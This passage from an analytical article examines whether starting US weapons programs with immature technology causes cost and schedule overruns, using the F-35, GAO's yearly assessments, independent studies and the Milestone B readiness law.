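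| Technology Refresh 3 about three years late | Immature processor design, a late sensor system and unstable software | Program officials |
| Lifetime cost up $38 billion through engine wear | Greater need for power and cooling than the program had projected | Program officials |

The processor in Technology Refresh 3 is the clearest case of an immature technology causing a delay. The 2001 list of eight technologies also included an integrated core processor, but this one is part of an upgrade that began long after the program started. Until the design matured, the supplier delivered too few processors, and those it delivered were late and had faults. Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because of Technology Refresh 3. By May 2025, the program had accepted 174 aircraft that were not yet capable of combat.

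Program officials told GAO that the overlap between development and production was largely why Lockheed Martin had delivered some aircraft that did not fully meet requirements. GAO counted 830 distinct departures from the contract, of which 475 remained open in March 2025. Some involved parts that cracked early or would not last the required 8,000 flight hours. In June 2025 the program asked for more than $283 million, partly to correct some of these defects.

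Congress received GAO's next annual review in June 2026, but the Pentagon blocked its public release after deciding that it contained Controlled Unclassified Information (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time*, 2026). The review was still unpublished in September, when Britain's defense ministry said it had not seen it (Allison, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, 2026). The 2025 review is therefore the latest public account of the fighter's development.

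A separate GAO report on maintenance, *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), found that the share of time the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. GAO had previously identified a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors as problems. The prognostics and support technologies on the 2001 list were supposed to make maintenance and supply easier.

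### The case for starting in 2001

The department had an aging fleet and a shrinking budget when it began preparing for the fighter in the 1990s. It wanted one family of aircraft to replace the F-16, the A-10, the Harrier and older F/A-18s, because operating fewer types would be cheaper. Each year of delay meant maintaining the old aircraft for another year, and perhaps paying to extend their lives. GAO did not estimate this cost in its 2000 and 2001 warnings, which is a serious gap in its argument for waiting.

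Waiting could also have endangered the program's funding because of the budget rules GAO had described in 1999. Contractors may also raise their prices during a delay. In its study of cost breaches, RAND reported the program office's estimate that a 14-month delay in awarding a contract for the Zumwalt-class destroyer added about $500 million to the cost of the first ship. That delay was over the type of contract, so it didn't mature the ship's technology.

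Supporters made a similar argument against slowing production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Struggling for Altitude*, written during the 2006 budget debate, warned that too much caution could destroy the fighter's advantage of relatively low unit cost.

A rough calculation suggests that a two-year delay would have paid for itself if it had avoided about 3 percent of the redesign cost. The redesign added 26 percent to a unit cost of $61.8 million, or about $16 million for each of 2,457 aircraft, for a total of almost $40 billion in 2002 dollars. The demonstration phase had cost a little over $2 billion in contracts across five years, so two more years at the same rate would have cost roughly $1 billion. The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the old aircraft, and flying complete prototypes might have cost much more than the earlier demonstrations.

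The department could also have started on time with a less ambitious fighter. In 2006 GAO pointed to the F-16, which reached the Air Force about four years after development began and gained new capabilities over the next three decades. This approach might have replaced the oldest aircraft sooner, but it would have been harder for the Marines, who needed vertical landing from the beginning.

### What a single program can show

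Hindsight could not have influenced the fighter's readiness grades, as it might have in the 1999 study, because the program office assigned them before the program started. GAO also predicted cost increases and delays, and both followed. But an overrun was fairly easy to predict for such an ambitious aircraft, and the Congressional Budget Office had predicted higher costs from its own estimates, without using readiness levels.

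A better test would be whether the least mature technologies caused the most trouble, as they did on the Comanche. This test is not possible because GAO kept the individual grades confidential. For example, the public record shows that the radar was incomplete in 2001, but not whether its grade was 4 or 6.

There is also no way to observe how the same fighter program would have gone if it had started two years later. If the delay had come with money for realistic tests, engineers might have found the excess weight before the department committed to a price and schedule. Otherwise, the extra time might have achieved as little as the six months in 2001 did. Congress might also have cancelled the program, leaving the services to buy more of their existing aircraft. The fighter's overruns are large enough to make it plausible that starting early made them worse, but measuring that effect would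 require comparable programs that started later.

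## GAO's yearly comparison of mature and immature starts

In its yearly assessments from 2005 to 2008, GAO compared programs that had started development with mature technology to those that had not. The best-known result is from 2006, when GAO reported that research and development costs had grown by an average of 4.8 percent in the mature group and 34.9 percent in the other. Only 10 percent of programs had started with all their critical technologies mature.

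The other years gave broadly similar results:

| Assessment | Share of programs mature at start | Development cost growth (mature; immature) | Unit cost growth (mature; immature) | Average delay (mature; immature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 15 percent | 9; 41 percent | Under 1; nearly 21 percent | 7; 13 months |
| 2006 | 10 percent | 4.8; 34.9 percent | Under 1; nearly 27 percent | – |
| 2007 | 16 percent | 2.6; 32.3 percent | Under 1; 30 percent | Under 1; over 20 months |
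| 2008 | 12 percent | "44 percent more" in the immature group | – | – |

The 2008 figure is ambiguous because GAO did not give an average for each group. If the mature programs had overrun by 10 percent, "44 percent more" could mean that the immature ones overran by 14.4 percent or by 54 percent. The second reading is closer to the gaps of about 30 percentage points in earlier years.

The schedule figures are less consistent than the cost figures. In 2005 the difference was small, with delays of 9 percent of the planned time for mature programs and 13 percent for immature ones. Two years later the gap had grown from 6 months to about 20.

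### The programs in each group

The mature group was very small. In 2006 GAO knew the starting maturity of 30 programs, and the 10 percent that started with mature technology amounted to three. GAO did not name them or say how many programs were in each group of the cost comparison. In 2008, 12 percent of 41 programs, or about five, started with mature technology, and GAO had usable cost data for 33 programs across both groups.

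In 2005 GAO named three programs that had started with mature technology: new engines for the C-5 transport aircraft, the Tactical Tomahawk (a new version of an existing cruise missile), and the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM). Their unit costs had changed by +8.2, −13.5 and +7.1 percent respectively, an average of 0.6 percent. GAO's unweighted average for all the mature programs was 0.68 percent, so these three may have been all or most of the group.

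GAO's 2005 assessment presented JASSM as a model program, with a high level of knowledge at each stage and minimal cost growth. But the low cost growth did not reflect the missile's reliability problems. In 2008, GAO reported that the missile had failed all four of its flight tests in 2007. Its reliability was below 60 percent more than five years after the production decision, and the Air Force stopped buying it until the problems could be solved.

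GAO probably counted the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle as an immature start. A program counted as mature only if all its critical technologies were mature, and in 2005 GAO listed the vehicle among those that had held their design review with immature technology. Its one late technology, the moving-map navigation system, may have been enough to put it in the immature group. The vehicle's overruns would then have raised the average for immature starts, although GAO blamed them mainly on a rushed design stage.

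The program offices supplied the maturity grades, and in most cases GAO did not check them or the choice of critical technologies. GAO also acknowledged that it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been many years earlier. Hindsight could therefore have influenced the grades, as it may have in the 1999 study.

### Weighting and chance

GAO weighted its averages by cost, so expensive programs counted for more. If a $90 billion program grows by 40 percent and a $10 billion program does not grow at all, the weighted average is 36 percent and the simple average is 20 percent. In 2006 the immature group included the Defense Department's two most expensive programs, the F-35 and Future Combat Systems (the Army's plan for a family of vehicles, sensors and weapons linked by a network).

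The gap, however, does not depend on the weighting. GAO's simple averages for unit cost growth in 2006 were 2.8 percent for mature programs and 19.8 percent for the others. In 2005, the simple averages were further apart than the weighted ones, at 0.68 and 25 percent.

It is harder to tell which programs GAO compared. In 2005, 2006 and 2007 it also published the total growth in development cost for a set of 26 or 27 programs with complete data. The totals were 42, 37 and 33.5 percent, each higher than the average for either group that year. The total could not exceed both averages if the two groups made up that set and GAO weighted everything the same way, so it must have used different programs or different weights. It may have weighted the groups by total program cost and the overall figure by development cost alone.

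The methodology appendices for 2005, 2006 and 2008 describe no test of statistical significance. One would have been useful because, even if maturity had no effect on cost, all three mature programs in a group of 26 would have below-median cost growth about 11 percent of the time.

Finding the same result in several years is weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO was largely measuring the same programs again. Of the 26 programs with complete data in 2006, 18 had also been in the 2005 set. In 2006 GAO said that a gap in knowledge raised the risk of problems but did not guarantee them. A year later the head of GAO, David Walker, called the link between knowledge and cost "real and predictable", which was too confident for a comparison based on so few mature programs.

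The level 6 results show how unstable averages for such small groups can be. The Defense Department pointed out in 2006 that its policy required only level 6, so GAO repeated the comparison at that level. Seven of the 30 programs (23 percent) then qualified as mature, and their average growth was 18.8 percent. If all seven had equal budgets, the four that met only the lower standard must have averaged about 29 percent, not much better than the 34.6 percent for programs that met neither standard.

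In 2007 GAO found that 32 percent of programs met the lower standard, level 6, twice as many as met its own standard, level 7. Costs in that 32 percent had grown by 8.4 percent. The same rough calculation gives cost growth of about 14 percent for the programs that met only the lower standard. Reaching level 6 therefore seemed to bring more than half the benefit of reaching level 7, though it had seemed to bring little the year before. The most likely reason for the change is that a few programs had entered or left the group.

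### A billion-dollar example

If two programs each expected to spend $1 billion on development, then at the 2006 rates the one with mature technology would overrun by $48 million and the one with immature technology by $349 million. If immature technology caused the whole difference, it would be worth spending up to about $300 million to mature the technology before starting. If it caused half the difference, the limit would be about $150 million.

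Whether $300 million would be enough depends on the technology. GAO said in 1999 that taking one technology beyond the laboratory stage could cost $100 million or more. In 2008 it counted 164 technologies that programs had accepted below level 6, or roughly four per program. Maturing four at that price would cost at least $400 million. But a program that starts early also has to pay for this work, and the $300 million would be in addition to whatever part of it the program's first estimate should already include.

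The saving also shrinks if the first estimate was too low. Suppose a careful estimator would have put the second program at $1,200 million. If it had waited for mature technology and overrun by 4.8 percent, it would have cost $1,258 million instead of $1,349 million. Waiting would have saved $91 million, less than a third of the saving implied by the published averages.

### Other differences between the groups

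Ambitious programs are more likely to need new technology, and they are also harder to design, build and manage. Putting new engines on an existing transport aircraft is a smaller undertaking than Future Combat Systems, which had 18 components and relied on separate radio and network programs. GAO reported in 2007 that both of those programs had problems of their own. Delays in them could have held up Future Combat Systems even if all the Army's own technologies had been at level 7. The 2005 schedule figures also suggest a difference in ambition. A 7-month delay that equals 9 percent implies a planned schedule of about six and a half years, while a 13-month delay that equals 13 percent implies more than eight.

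Program age can also distort the comparison, because overruns take time to appear. GAO examined 29 programs that had completed development and found that their development costs had risen by a total of 28.3 percent. Only 8.5 percentage points of that increase had appeared by the average design review, about halfway through development. A group with many young programs will therefore show smaller overruns than it will eventually have.

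Differences in program age probably made the 2006 gap between mature and immature starts look smaller than it was, so age is a poor explanation for that year's result. All 16 programs that had started development but not yet held a design review had begun with immature technology, and most had not yet seen significant cost growth. Including them would have lowered the immature group's average.

Differences in the first estimates are a more serious problem. In 2007 GAO still named pressure to keep programs funded as one cause of low cost estimates and optimistic schedules. Managers also had little time to face the consequences. GAO found that managers in 39 programs started since March 2001 had served an average of 17 months so far, while the department's policy called for about four years.

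In his introduction to the 2007 assessment, Walker gave decision makers three choices: accept the situation, demand more knowledge before approving programs, or raise cost estimates to reflect the missing knowledge. Raising estimates would reduce measured cost growth without making any weapon cheaper. GAO's averages cannot show how much of the gap between mature and immature starts comes from low estimates.

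The gap in cost growth was even larger between programs whose requirements changed and those whose requirements did not. Of the 46 programs GAO surveyed in 2008, 63 percent reported changes to their requirements since development began. Development costs had grown by an average of 72 percent in these programs and 11 percent in the others. GAO excluded the C-130J transport aircraft from the 72 percent average because its cost growth was so extreme that including it would have raised the average to 210 percent.

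Changes in requirements can raise costs independently of immature technology, but they can also result from it. If the Army adds a new mission to a helicopter halfway through development, the cost will rise no matter how mature the sensors were at the start. If it relaxes a requirement because a sensor does not work, the immature sensor is the underlying cause. GAO counted additions, reductions and postponements alike and did not examine their size.

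Programs that had finished most of their drawings by the design review also did better. In 2005 GAO reported that their development costs had grown by 6 percent and their schedules by 11 months, against 46 percent and 29 months for programs without a stable design. GAO left the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, out of the better group because its design had changed significantly since 1986. The V-22's development costs had risen 129 percent, so including it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

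These gaps cannot be added together, because the same program may have had immature technology, unfinished drawings and changing requirements. To separate their effects, GAO would have needed programs that differed in only one of these ways, or enough programs to adjust for the others statistically. It had neither, with only three to five mature programs a year.

### Statistical tests since 2018

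In 2018 GAO published a statistical analysis, which it called exploratory, of 15 programs that had reached production. GAO examined eight recommended practices, including maturing technology and testing a production-standard prototype. For each practice, it compared average cost and schedule growth in programs that had followed it with growth in those that had not. It then tested whether the differences were statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level.

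Three of the eight practices went with significantly lower growth:

- demonstrating all critical technologies in a relevant environment before development started, in a form very close to the final one
- holding a preliminary design review before development started
- releasing at least 90 percent of the design drawings by the critical design review.

In a presentation of the results, GAO put the difference in cost growth at 56 to 63 percentage points.

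Technology maturity was therefore significant, but at level 6. Demonstration in a realistic environment (level 7, GAO's own standard) was a separate item among the eight and was not one of the three. Too few programs may have reached level 7 for the test to detect a benefit. Still, the result supports the standard in the law more than the higher one GAO recommends, whereas the 2006 averages had favored GAO's.

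The test improved on the earlier averages but had limits. If none of the eight practices mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one practice would look significant for cost, and a very small chance that three would. However, the tests were not independent, since a well-run program probably follows several good practices at once. Comparing averages also doesn't adjust for ambition or optimistic estimates.

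In 2019 GAO expanded the analysis to 17 programs and again found that the three practices were associated with better results. This was hardly an independent test, because at most a few of the programs could have been new.

The familiar figures from GAO's later work concern the design review rather than technology maturity. Defense One (2022) reported GAO's finding that completing a preliminary design review before launching a program could save 36 percent on cost growth and 31 percent on schedule growth. These percentages can be read in two ways. If the 36 percent is a share of the growth, a program that would have overrun its cost by 50 percent would overrun by 32 percent instead, or by 14 percent if the figure is in percentage points. The percentages don't show how many programs the finding is based on.

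The trade publication ExecutiveGov described another GAO analysis, of 21 programs, which found no clear relationship between contract type and how well a program did. Again, programs that held the design review before development had better cost and schedule results.

A preliminary design review can reveal problems that readiness levels miss, because reviewers consider whether the parts will work together in one design. For example, development of the Aerial Common Sensor, a surveillance aircraft for the Army and Navy, began in July 2004 with one of its six critical technologies mature and two more close to it. Five months later, the contractor reported that the aircraft's structure could not carry the weight of the equipment it needed. The Army terminated the contract in January 2006, according to GAO.

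Raising every sensor to level 7 on a larger test aircraft might not have exposed this problem, but adding up the weights in an early design probably would have. A Navy-led team that reviewed the program blamed poor management by the contractor, missing specifications for subcontractors and too little study of integration before development began.

Only 10 percent of the 39 programs that gave GAO the relevant dates in 2008 had completed a design review before committing to development. The others held theirs about two and a half years into development on average. Programs with simple designs can more easily finish the review early, so some of the 36 percent may reflect easier projects.

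## Independent tests of GAO's finding

Researchers outside GAO have tested whether mature technology leads to better results, and their findings are mixed. Nearly all relied on the readiness grades, drawing counts or survey answers in GAO's yearly assessments, so their work independently checks GAO's analysis but not its data.

### The technology and design standards

*The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct test. It examined whether programs that met GAO's standards had smaller changes in cost and schedule during engineering and manufacturing development. Programs that met the design standard, which depends on the share of finished drawings, had less cost growth and less delay. Programs that met the technology standard, with every critical technology at technology readiness level 7 or higher at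 Milestone B, had less delay, but Katz and colleagues found no relationship with cost.

In a dissertation of the same title (2018), Katz adds that there was no good evidence that the Defense Department's lower standard affected cost or schedule. Bakke and Haskins (2018), in *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox*, interpret the results as a sign that a mature design at the critical design review matters more than readiness levels.

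An early version of the research, Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, gave a different answer on cost. It found that programs with more mature technology at the start had less cost growth, as well as less delay, by the design review. The researchers began with 128 programs that GAO had covered, removed ships as well as programs that had too little data, and randomly chose 32 of the remaining 54, with eight each from the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and joint programs. They measured delay as a percentage of the time originally planned between two milestones, and cost growth as a percentage of the original unit cost.

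Their curves accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in both delay and cost growth. Individual programs vary too much for such a close fit, so the researchers presumably fitted the curves to group averages, which hide the differences within each group. They planned to add more programs and margins of error. By 2015 the relationship with cost had disappeared, so it evidently depended on which programs they included or how they analyzed them.

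The 2015 result is still only weak evidence that mature technology has no effect on cost. Few programs start with mature technology, and cost growth varies widely, so a small study can easily miss a large effect. Suppose 5 of 32 programs start mature, which is close to the usual share in GAO's assessments, and that cost growth within each group has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

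40 × √(1/5 + 1/27) ≈ 19.5 percentage points.

The difference would be statistically significant in a conventional test only if it were at least about 40 points, twice its standard error. If mature technology really reduced cost growth by 30 points, roughly the gap in GAO's 2006 averages, the test would miss the effect about two times in three. This calculation uses an assumed standard deviation, but the true one would have to be well below 40 points for the test to be reliable.

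A significant result for schedule and a nonsignificant one for cost are not enough to show that technology affects schedules more than costs. If the p-value were 0.04 for schedule and 0.08 for cost, only the schedule result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence for an effect on cost would be nearly as strong.

Researchers also disagree about which readiness level matters. Katz and colleagues found a benefit at level 7, while GAO's own 2018 analysis found one at level 6 and not at level 7. Bakke and Haskins report a 2012 study by Dacus that measured how far each technology fell short of level 8. One of its formulas squares each shortfall and adds up the results:

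S = Σ (8 − TRL)².

The formula gives most weight to the least mature technologies, so one technology at level 4 scores 16, while four at level 7 score only 4 in total. Dacus also set a limit of about three levels on a project's largest shortfall. Projects within the limit were on average 7.7 months late and 3.2 percent over planned cost, while the others were 31.2 months late and 35.5 percent over. These cost figures are close to GAO's 2006 averages of 4.8 and 34.9 percent, although Dacus's dividing line is lower than GAO's.

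The way researchers combine readiness levels may matter as much as the levels themselves. In *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk*, Walan (2018) wrote that nobody had yet shown a statistically significant link between a system's overall technology maturity and its cost growth. Walan calculated a new system-wide score from the existing readiness levels and found that it predicted cost risk. The score needs testing on new programs, because trying several ways to combine the same levels makes it more likely that one will seem to predict cost risk by chance.

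### Overruns after technologies matured

A different objection is that many programs overrun even with mature technology. *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems* (McKeon, 2012) followed eight programs through GAO's assessments from 2003 to 2011. They included the F-35, the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, the Reaper and Global Hawk drones, and Excalibur, a guided artillery shell. Six of the eight had significant delays and overruns after reporting that their technologies were mature. McKeon concluded that readiness levels are not a good indicator of how a program will perform.

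This result is compatible with GAO's finding, which concerns the state of technology when a program starts. Suppose a program starts with an unfinished radar, engineers design the aircraft around it, and the radar reaches level 7 five years later. If the finished radar is heavier than expected, they may have to redesign the aircraft's nose. The cost would appear after the radar matured, even though the early start caused it. McKeon also had no comparison group of programs that started with mature technology.

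McKeon's findings about design are a bigger problem for GAO. Some programs reported suspiciously round percentages of completed drawings, in exact multiples of 10. In many cases the percentage fell after reaching 98 or more, which suggests that engineers had redesigned parts or released drawings too early. A program could therefore meet GAO's 90 percent standard without a stable design. But random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain why Katz and colleagues found a benefit from finished drawings.

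*A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs* (Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite of GAO's pattern. In data compiled from GAO's assessments of 19 programs between 2003 and 2017, programs that began development with a larger share of mature technologies had more cost growth (p = 0.0005). If maturity and cost growth were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear in about 1 in 2,000 samples.

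But Hans and colleagues used total program cost, which also depends on how many weapons the services buy. Dividing the totals by the quantities in their data changes the picture for five of the programs:

| Program | State of technology | Quantity | Change in total cost | Change in cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHA 6 amphibious assault ship | Mature at start | 1 to 3 | +190 percent | −3 percent |
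| JASSM missile | Mature at start | 2,469 to 5,018 | +216 percent | +55 percent |
| AEHF communications satellite | All 14 technologies mature | 5 to 6 | +106 percent | +72 percent |
| Excalibur artillery shell | Immature early in the program | 76,677 to 7,474 | −62 percent | +292 percent |
| Zumwalt-class destroyer | 1 of 12 technologies mature in 2006 | 32 to 3 | −37 percent | +568 percent |

The three programs with mature technology did worst by total cost but best by cost per unit. The LHA 6 program's cost tripled mainly because the Navy ordered three ships instead of one, while Excalibur and the Zumwalt appear to have saved money because the services cut their orders by about 90 percent. Cost per unit exaggerates the growth in those two programs because the development cost is spread over fewer weapons. Even so, changes in quantity could easily have produced the result that Hans and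 colleagues reported.

*Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021) also found that mature technology was associated with higher cost growth but less delay. The study covered 43 Air Force laboratory projects, which come before weapons programs. Several of its measures recorded the readiness level a project had reached by its last report, so it provides little evidence about the effect of starting with immature technology. The Air Force may have given more money to projects that were going well, which would raise both their costs and their final readiness levels.

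### Prototypes before development

Testing a prototype is one way to bring technology to level 6 or 7. In *The Effects of System Prototype Demonstrations on Weapon Systems*, Copeland, Holzer and colleagues (2015) compared 70 major programs they classed as having demonstrated a system prototype before development with 47 that had not.

| Measure | With early prototype | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cost growth since first full estimate | About 21 percent | About 21 percent |
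| Cost growth, 2006 to 2011 | 7.8 percent | 17.6 percent |
| Time from program start to first operational use | 9.1 years | 11.0 years |
| Drawings released by critical design review | 74 percent | 51 percent |
| Delay in reaching that review | 2 percent | 12 percent |

Copeland and colleagues described the difference in cost growth between 2006 and 2011 as a reduction of as much as 125 percent, but they divided by the smaller number. The correct reduction is about 56 percent. More importantly, there was no difference in cost growth since the first full estimate, which is GAO's measure of overruns. The design results are more encouraging because prototypes may help programs finish their drawings on time, which is consistent with the results of Katz and colleagues.

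Among the programs with prototypes, those that spent longer on technology development beforehand had less cost growth since their first full estimate. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. This is some of the better evidence for GAO's advice. But a longer early phase also gives estimators more information before they make the first estimate, which could reduce measured growth without making the weapon cheaper.

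The main weakness of the study is how Copeland and colleagues decided which programs had used prototypes. If a program had graded its critical technologies since 2001, they assumed it had reached level 6 and therefore demonstrated a prototype. Yet by their own count, 25 of 112 programs entered development with technologies below level 6. They also assumed that programs had used prototypes if they went through an earlier demonstration phase, and had not if they began directly at development. Their comparison may therefore partly reflect the programs' ages, since newer programs had less time to overrun.

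*Effectiveness of Competitive Prototyping and Preliminary Design Review Prior to Milestone B* (Fast, 2014) used a GAO survey to identify programs that, before Milestone B, had both demonstrated their technology on prototypes at technology readiness level 6 and held a preliminary design review. In the 2011 data, 33 of 89 programs had done both. These programs were more likely than the others to have unit costs below the original estimate, but no less likely to have officially reported a serious delay. The 2012 data gave similar results.

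This is the reverse of what Katz and colleagues found for mature technology, which was associated with less delay but not with lower cost growth. The studies used different standards and measures, so both results could be correct. Fast's comparison was also rough, because some of the other 56 programs may have followed the same practices. Fast also counted a program whose unit cost fell by 1 percent the same as one whose cost fell by half.

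Earlier studies of prototyping also disagreed. According to Fast, a 1992 RAND study that built a database of 287 programs found no significant difference between programs with and without prototypes, because too many other factors affected the results. A later RAND review concluded that statistical studies linked prototyping before the development decision to lower cost growth.

### Maturity and delay during development

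Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, studied maturity after development had begun. They used 151 observations of 48 programs from reports published between 2007 and 2017. Programs rarely publish their readiness levels, so the researchers estimated them from tests and milestones. For example, they assigned level 6 to a program that had completed its critical design review and level 8 to one that had reached its production decision.

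Programs whose schedules had grown more tended to be at lower levels. The odds of being at a lower level were about nine times as high for a program whose schedule had doubled as for one with no schedule growth, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 34. For schedule growth of 25 percent, the same model implies odds about 1.7 times as high.

Delay may lower a program's estimated maturity, rather than low maturity causing the delay. If a shipyard strike delays a ship's sea trials by a year, the ship will have completed fewer tests and will get a lower estimated maturity level, however good its technology is. Kamp and Malalla suggest that managers use missed schedules as a sign of immaturity. That may be useful advice, but it does not establish what caused the delay.

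They also analyzed GAO's own ratings of whether programs had mature technology. Ten factors predicted these ratings, including the research and development budget, but schedule growth did not. A program with twice the budget had roughly half the odds of being rated mature, after allowing for the other factors. Programs with unstable requirements also had lower odds. These results support the suspicion that programs with immature technology are often larger and more ambitious.

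### Causes of cost breaches

Official investigations of programs that breach their cost limits can look for causes directly, but they do not always identify technology as the main one. Arnold and colleagues analyzed the F-35's 2010 breach and counted only estimating errors as a root cause. Low estimates also seem important across programs. Hans and colleagues cite a 2011 study of 92 major programs by Hofbauer and colleagues, who found that inaccurate cost estimates correlated most strongly with cost growth.

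Hans and colleagues also counted the reasons GAO gave for overruns and delays in their 19 programs. The most common were unexpected technical difficulties, testing problems, immature technology, immature designs and poorly handled requirements. Immature technology was a significant reason mainly in the first half of each program's record, while testing problems became more important in the second half. The count probably overstates the role of technology and design, because GAO's assessments routinely discuss both.

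These categories overlap too much to show what share of breaches immature technology caused. Suppose an estimator has to assume a weight for a sensor that nobody has built. The estimator assumes 50 kilograms, and the finished sensor weighs 90. An investigator could attribute the extra cost to an estimating error, a technology problem or bad management by the official who approved the program.

Cost growth may also depend on how tight budgets are when a program starts. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) reported unit cost growth of about 30 percent for programs started when budgets were tight and about 10 percent for others. The department did not yet know why. Sponsors competing for scarce money may promise lower costs, in which case the difference would come from low initial estimates. They may also cut early technology work to save money,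 which would make immature technology part of the explanation.

### Mature technology and the Constellation frigate

Mature technology was not enough to prevent cost and schedule growth in the AEHF satellite program. According to Hans and colleagues, all 14 of the satellites' critical technologies were mature, but the program still had trouble testing them and making them work together. The planned time to first operational use grew from 111 to 170 months, and the cost per satellite rose by 72 percent.

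The LHA 6 assault ship also began development with mature technologies, but only 65 percent of its design drawings were complete. Shipbuilders then had to redo a lot of work during construction, and the planned time to first use grew from 146 to 176 months. The average cost per ship did not rise, but the first ship could still have gone over budget if the later two cost less to build.

The Constellation-class frigate had more serious design trouble. The Navy adapted it from a European frigate already in service, which should have made it a relatively safe choice. But the design kept changing, and in November 2025 the Navy cut the planned class from 20 ships to two. Moving a cabin or adding equipment can change a ship's weight, wiring and piping, even if every piece of equipment works by itself.

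The frigate is stronger evidence against relying on readiness levels if the Navy had rated all its critical technologies mature, which would make it another case like LHA 6 but with a worse outcome. If some were immature, they may have forced some of the design changes. A ship that uses only familiar equipment could also have no critical technologies to rate, so it would raise no concern in a readiness assessment however much its designers had changed the original ship.

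### GAO's best replies

GAO's best reply to Katz and colleagues is that delay is harmful even without measured cost growth, partly because the new program's budget excludes the upkeep of older weapons. Long delays probably raise the new program's own costs too, so Katz and colleagues may have found no effect on cost growth because they studied too few mature programs or too short a period.

GAO can answer the examples of programs that overran despite mature technology by saying that it never regarded mature technology as sufficient. Its second knowledge point calls for a stable design, which LHA 6 and the frigate lacked. This reply is fair, but if GAO can attribute every failure of a mature program to a later stage, its claim about technology becomes hard to disprove, so the design standard needs its own evidence.

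In 2020 GAO reported that schedules had grown by 10 percent in programs that released at least 90 percent of their drawings by the critical design review, and by 50 percent in the others. Unit cost growth was about 51 percentage points lower in the first group. Schedules grew by 13 percent in programs that had tested an integrated prototype of the whole system by that review, and by 43 percent in programs that had not. These results agree with those of Katz and colleagues but, like theirs, may partly reflect easier projects.

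The objection about low estimates is harder to answer. GAO can argue that estimators need real technology to work from, because once engineers have built and tested a sensor, they know its weight, its power consumption and something about its price. If so, maturing technology first would prevent some bad estimates and make budgets more reliable, and it might persuade the department to reject a weapon it could not afford. But it would not necessarily make any particular weapon cheaper, and it would not stop a sponsor from deliberately understating the cost.

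Requiring mature technology, as GAO recommends, could reduce overruns even if ambition, not immature technology, causes them. A program that has to wait for mature technology must either prove its most ambitious features before it starts or leave them for a later version, so the requirement could make programs less ambitious. The drawback is that the military would get less capable weapons at first.

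## The readiness rule for starting a major program

Long before GAO's 1999 study, officials were trying to check technology before committing to weapons. According to *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol and Tate, 2016), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, in the mid-1960s the Defense Department and the services had to judge a weapon's technology ready before companies could prepare a contract proposal. In 1969 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard added a separate phase for reducing risk before full development. But the department had no common scale for readiness, so the Army could rate the Comanche's infrared sensor a moderate risk when it was only at readiness level 3.

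The department endorsed readiness levels for new major programs in 2001. In May 2003 it added a minimum level to its main acquisition instruction. Programs could use a technology in product development only if it had been demonstrated in a relevant environment (level 6) or, preferably, an operational one (level 7). If a technology fell short, the program had to find a mature alternative that met the users' needs.

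By 2009 the department had accepted GAO's finding, but it stated the finding more strongly than the evidence justified. In a document from that year, quoted by Ritschel and colleagues, the department wrote that programs entering engineering and manufacturing development with immature technology "will incur cost growth and schedule slippage."

### The certification at Milestone B

Congress turned the policy into law in January 2006. Before a major program could pass Milestone B, the official responsible for approving it had to certify that its technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment. Depending on the program, this official is the department's acquisition chief or a service's head of acquisition. The official could not delegate the certification.

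The official could waive the requirement if necessary to meet critical national security objectives, but had to send the reasons to the congressional defense committees within 30 days. In 2008 Congress also required program managers to report any change that undermined the certification, and the official could then withdraw it.

The 2006 law did not require anyone outside the program to check the technology. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 made the certification depend on an independent review by the department's director of research and engineering. It also required a preliminary design review before Milestone B, which GAO's later statistical work linked to lower cost growth. Until a program with a waiver met the requirements, its budget documents had to state prominently that it had not met them.

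The 2009 act also addressed low initial estimates. It required the department's director of cost assessment, who works outside the program office, to agree to the program's cost and schedule estimates. This was sensible, but it makes the effect of the technology rule harder to measure. If cost growth had fallen after 2009, either mature technology or more realistic estimates could have been the reason.

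In 2016 Congress replaced the research director's review with an independent technical risk assessment. Under the U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments* section, the Secretary of Defense must conduct or approve one before Milestone B and another before production. Each assessment must identify any critical technologies or manufacturing processes that nobody has successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment.

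Until Congress dropped the requirement in December 2024, the section also required an assessment at Milestone A, the previous decision point, to identify technologies that needed more work. That assessment could show that a sensor needed more work while the program still had time to finish it cheaply. By Milestone B, the program may already have a budget and schedule that depend on the sensor working.

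The main changes were:

| Period | Duty of the approving official | Independent check named in law | If the technology is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2009 | Certify that the technology has been demonstrated | None | Refuse approval or issue a waiver |
| 2009 to 2016 | Same | Review by the research and engineering chief | Same, with a notice in budget documents after a waiver |
| 2016 to 2024 | Same | Independent technical risk assessment | Same |
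| Since December 2024 | Confirm that the decision considered whether the technology has been demonstrated | Independent technical risk assessment | No waiver needed |

### Why the law settled on level 6

The 2006 law adopted level 6, the minimum in the department's 2003 policy, but left out the policy's preference for level 7. The law does not give a reason. The department had already defended level 6 in the dispute over the Joint Strike Fighter, arguing that fitting technologies together was part of product development and that a program should not have to finish that work before starting.

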